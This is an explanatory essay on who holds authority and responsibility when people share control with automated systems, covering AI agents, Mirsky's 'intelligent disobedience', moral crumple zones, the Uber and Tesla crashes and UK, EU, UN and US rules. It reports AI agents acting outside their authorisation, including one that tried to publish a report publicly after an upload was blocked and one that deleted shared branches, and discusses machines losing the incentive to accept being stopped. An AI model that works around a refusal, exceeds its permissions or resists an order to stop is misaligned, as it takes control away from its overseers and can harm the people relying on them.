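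Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorisation in more serious ways during 2026. Bodkin and colleagues note that prominent incidents involved models the companies had not released to the public, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered them. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

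These events show that designers can't assume agents will stay subordinate to people. How often agents overstep is unknown, because nobody has published a count of the tasks in which they could have. OpenAI's decision also shows that, as with driverless taxis, the company kept effective final authority over the system as a whole. It could withhold the system even though supervisors couldn't rely on controlling each action.

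An AI agent that is refused a single action still has its goal and may look for another way to reach it. By contrast, a pilot who disconnects an autopilot ends its attempt to follow the old path. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but an automatic check stopped it. A useful refusal therefore has to cover the outcome the person wants to prevent, or they may have to refuse the same thing repeatedly in different forms. Limits on what the agent can access avoid this problem as long as the agent can't get around them.

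### When an agent should decline

Perfect obedience isn't ideal either. A guide dog told to go forward will refuse if a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that AI agents should have a similar ability, and describes five steps for using it. The agent keeps its standing goals in mind, such as the person's safety, and interprets the immediate instruction. It infers how the person plans to achieve their aim, then checks that plan against the standing goals and the instruction. If it finds a conflict, it asks a question, proposes an alternative or, if necessary, overrides the command.

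The third step lets the agent object early. Suppose a blind person asks a guide robot for a series of turns that are each safe but lead to a crossing the person can't manage. A robot that judged each command separately would object only at the kerb, but one that understood the plan could suggest another route before they got there.

The case for letting an agent decline an action is strong when the agent has information the person lacks. Declining is also usually a mild use of power. Anthropic's automatic mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but the user keeps final authority because they can leave that mode or run the command themselves.

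At Mirsky's third level, the agent temporarily takes control, as a guide dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. At the fourth, it breaks the limits on its operation. Mirsky's examples are a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to move explosives away from a fire, and a car that exceeds the speed limit during a passenger's medical emergency. At the fifth, the agent rejects its mission altogether.

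The main argument against letting agents break their limits for a good reason is that it relies on them inferring what people want, and they already make mistakes doing that. The agent that deleted the shared branches had also formed a view of the user's plan. If an agent with this permission is wrong about the reason, it will break limits it should have kept. Observers can't tell a justified breach from an unjustified one until somebody investigates. A guide dog is a reassuring comparison partly because it has a narrow job, trains with its handler and can do only limited harm. An agent with a command line has none of these safeguards unless someone imposes them.

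Disobedience also makes a machine less predictable, and Billings held that people can't monitor what they can't predict. Disobeying the user may not transfer authority to the machine, because the developer or the user's employer often chose the standing goals that the agent weighs against the user's order. When an agent declines a programmer's command, for example, it may be following a company rule.

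The best rule at present is probably to let agents question or decline an order, but not take a different action instead or prevent the person from acting. They shouldn't be able to decline an order to stop, however, because an agent that declines to delete a file leaves things as they are, while one that declines to stop keeps acting against the person's will. The off-switch game showed that a machine's incentive to accept an order to stop can disappear as it becomes more certain of what the person wants, so the means of stopping it shouldn't depend on its agreement.

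This rule would forbid the warehouse robot from saving the building, and a refusal can do harm if the person has no other way to act in time. Designers can reduce this risk by permitting specific emergency actions in advance, as they did for the fighter's automatic pull-up. Those permissions are easiest to defend where the danger is well understood, the machine's error rate is known and the person can still cancel the action.

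## Responsibility and law when authority is shared

If an AI agent deletes a database after a tired programmer has approved its fiftieth command of the day, the programmer may be held responsible for the loss. Drivers, pilots and weapon crews can be in the same position when they have the authority to overrule a machine but not the time or information to do so. After an accident they are still easy to blame because they were there and either did nothing or did the wrong thing, while the designers made their choices months or years earlier, somewhere else.

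### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and it also disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB's preliminary report found that Uber's system had determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. Uber had switched off its own emergency braking to avoid erratic stops and relied on the driver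 to brake, but had not designed the system to alert the driver.

Early headlines were about the self-driving car, but coverage turned to the driver after the release of video that showed her looking down. The local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and police later said the driver had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

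The safety driver was partly to blame, since someone watching the road might well have seen the pedestrian in time. But Uber had made safety depend on a person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, and the vigilance studies Bainbridge cited suggest people can't do that. An investigator who considers only the last few seconds before the crash will miss Uber's decision.

Elish also traces this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, the failure is recorded as human error, even if the handover itself was the problem. Courts have treated the pilot-in-command rule as settling who is liable, so pilots have kept most of the responsibility despite giving up much of the control.

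The evidence for this is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, mostly American. It shows that moral crumple zones occur, but not how often. Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s when technicians typed commands quickly. Press reports and lawsuits blamed the computer and its manufacturer, not the technicians, who could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain.

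An obvious objection is that operators who can't be punished will take less care. A driver who responds only to incentives will pay attention if

*effort of paying attention < reduction in the chance of an accident × penalty*

Suppose the penalty is equivalent to $1 million and attention lowers the chance of a serious accident by one in a million per trip. Attention is then worth a dollar a trip to the driver. If the car gives so little warning that attention lowers the chance by only one in a hundred million, it is worth a cent. Raising the penalty a hundredfold would restore the incentive, but so would a usable warning. The warning would also prevent accidents among drivers who are already trying.

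The same reasoning applies to the manufacturer, which gains little from better warnings if drivers pay for every crash. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep operators liable for what they can control, such as whether they watch television at the wheel, but not for everything. Elish doesn't propose to excuse operators entirely, and accepts that society has to hold humans accountable because it can't hold machines accountable. She complains that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers'.

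### Control without a hand on the controls

If the person nearest the machine often lacks real control, someone else may have it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans must keep such control, but policy-makers lacked a detailed account of what it meant. Being present isn't enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control.

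The two philosophers set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It answered correctly at first but mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf.

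Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designed it or uses it. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The decision that makes someone responsible can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

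The Uber car failed the tracking condition because it kept going when a person appeared in front of it, despite the relevant human reason to avoid hitting anyone. A watchful driver could have made up for this failure, because the conditions apply to the people and the machine together.

Tracing is less certain. Uber's engineers presumably knew that the emergency braking was off, and the driver knew that stopping the car was her job. If the engineers considered safety her responsibility and she overestimated the car, then nobody both understood the car's limits and felt responsible for safety. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who feel responsible but don't know its limits.

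Suppose Uber had run the car only in a separate lane closed to pedestrians, and an engineer had chosen that lane because they knew the car might not recognise pedestrians, and had accepted responsibility for the choice. The car would then avoid hitting people because the lane kept it out of the situation it couldn't handle, and its behaviour would trace back to the engineer. Both conditions could be met with nobody at the wheel. Companies that run driverless taxis with remote assistance rely on something similar when they decide where their cars may operate.

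Under this account, operators also have a duty to check beforehand whether a machine will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check reasonably easy. Boeing made the check impossible for 737 MAX pilots by leaving MCAS out of their manual.

The account is better at locating responsibility than at settling final authority. A system could meet both conditions even if nobody could stop it once it had started. Meeting them also does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both. The philosophers also leave open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. A regulator would have to settle both questions before testing a car against the tracking condition.

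### Four legal answers

Legislators and officials have divided authority and responsibility in quite different ways.

| Instrument | Who may override the machine | Who answers for harm | Must the override work in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Road Traffic (1968, as amended) | The driver, or whoever national law allows | National law decides | Only through technical rules for vehicles |
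| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The person in the seat, if the car has one | For the driving, mainly the company behind the system | Yes, when the car asks the person to take over |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people assigned to oversee the system | Other laws decide | Yes, oversight must be effective |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon, under existing law | Partly, through testing, training and clear controls |

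The 1968 convention originally required every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control his vehicle". This puts the whole duty on the driver, whether or not the car makes it possible to fulfil. An amendment in force since 2016 allows systems that influence the driving if they meet international technical rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The treaty therefore doesn't require an override for systems that meet the technical rules.

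Under a further amendment, in force since July 2022, an automated driving system in use counts as meeting the requirement for a driver, provided that the system and its operation comply with national rules. This exception applies only in the country that made those rules. The technical rules can be more demanding than the treaty. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop itself.

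Britain has gone furthest in relieving the person in the vehicle of responsibility for how it drives. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge", someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but isn't controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. With some exceptions, this person does not commit "an offence arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which takes on responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Victims can claim from the vehicle's insurer under an earlier law, and the insurer can then pursue the manufacturer.

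The immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so it wouldn't excuse a person for being drunk or unlicensed. It can continue briefly after a handover. If the car has already made a crash likely when the person takes the wheel, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still protects that person unless their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This directly remedies the moral crumple zone, because a person who takes over at the last second no longer bears all the blame.

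The Act also requires the car to communicate clearly when it asks the person to take over, a request called a "transition demand", according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The person must have enough time to prepare and take control. Officials are still working out the details, and Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the government has raised the idea of a minimum interval.

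None of this has been tested in court. Ministers have brought parts of the Act into force, including permits for automated passenger services in May 2026, but the government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to implement the Act in 2027. Under the Act, users get the immunity only if the car drives itself "safely and legally", while drivers whom the car merely assists remain liable. Most cars that steer and brake for people today only assist the driver, and the problem of inattentive supervisors is worst in these cars. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, from January 2027 regulations will restrict companies from marketing such cars as self-driving, which should at least reduce false expectations.

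Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

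Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the clearest legal demand that an override be usable, though it sets no measurable threshold for "effectively". A permission prompt like the ones Anthropic's testers mostly approved without noticing the danger would be a doubtful way to comply. But most coding agents aren't high-risk systems under the Act, and Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. It also doesn't determine who compensates a victim. Companies that break the rules face fines, while claims for harm fall under product liability and national law.

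The duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, training, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get an operator's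 input before continuing.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, or guarantee enough time to veto one. "Appropriate" can mean that a commander exercised judgment hours earlier, when choosing where to deploy the weapon. That could satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven if the commander understood the weapon. Requiring approval for every shot would not have been a reliable safeguard, since the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado approved the launch. The provisions on testing and training, where the Army had fallen short before 2003, are more useful. People who authorise or operate these weapons must follow the law of war, but the directive gives victims no claim to compensation.

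### The verdict against Tesla

American courts have had to divide responsibility for crashes involving driver assistance without a law like Britain's. The best-known case began in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, when George McGee's Tesla Model S hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes how McGee and the car shared control. He had engaged Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, whose cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. He then pressed the accelerator and reached 62, overriding the limit while the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

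McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but gave no warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut down 1.65 seconds before the impact and gave only a visual alert, which McGee couldn't see because he was looking at the floor.

But McGee was much better placed to act than the Uber driver. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which at 62 miles per hour is about 11 seconds. He knew that the car would not stop for signs and that driving safely was his job. However, he testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car. In three months the system had issued him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car into park and back into drive, and carrying on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this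 but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that blaming the driver had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The Key Largo case was the first in which the victims were outside the car and had no say in how anyone used Autopilot. Before the trial, the judge ruled that McGee's admitted carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

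In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the award at $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

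One issue in the appeal is whether a manufacturer must protect people from a driver who overrides its system. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot where it wasn't suitable, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber argues that none was standard in 2019, and that ordinary buyers would not expect a car to retake control from a driver who was accelerating.

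That is a reasonable argument against the braking feature, which would also have stopped cars for hazards that weren't there. It is weaker against the other two, because neither has to override the driver. Blocking Autopilot on that road would have left McGee driving the car himself. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software let them use it elsewhere.

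Tesla's argument on causation is stronger. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. The jury had to judge whether McGee was more willing to look away because he expected the car to stop, which is plausible but impossible to prove for a single crash.

The two sides were still arguing the appeal in autumn 2026. The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla says McGee's recklessness caused it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court could also uphold Tesla's share of the blame but reduce the punitive damages, which are nearly five times the compensation.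 Even then, manufacturers would have a financial reason to limit where drivers can use such systems and to act on repeated signs of inattention.
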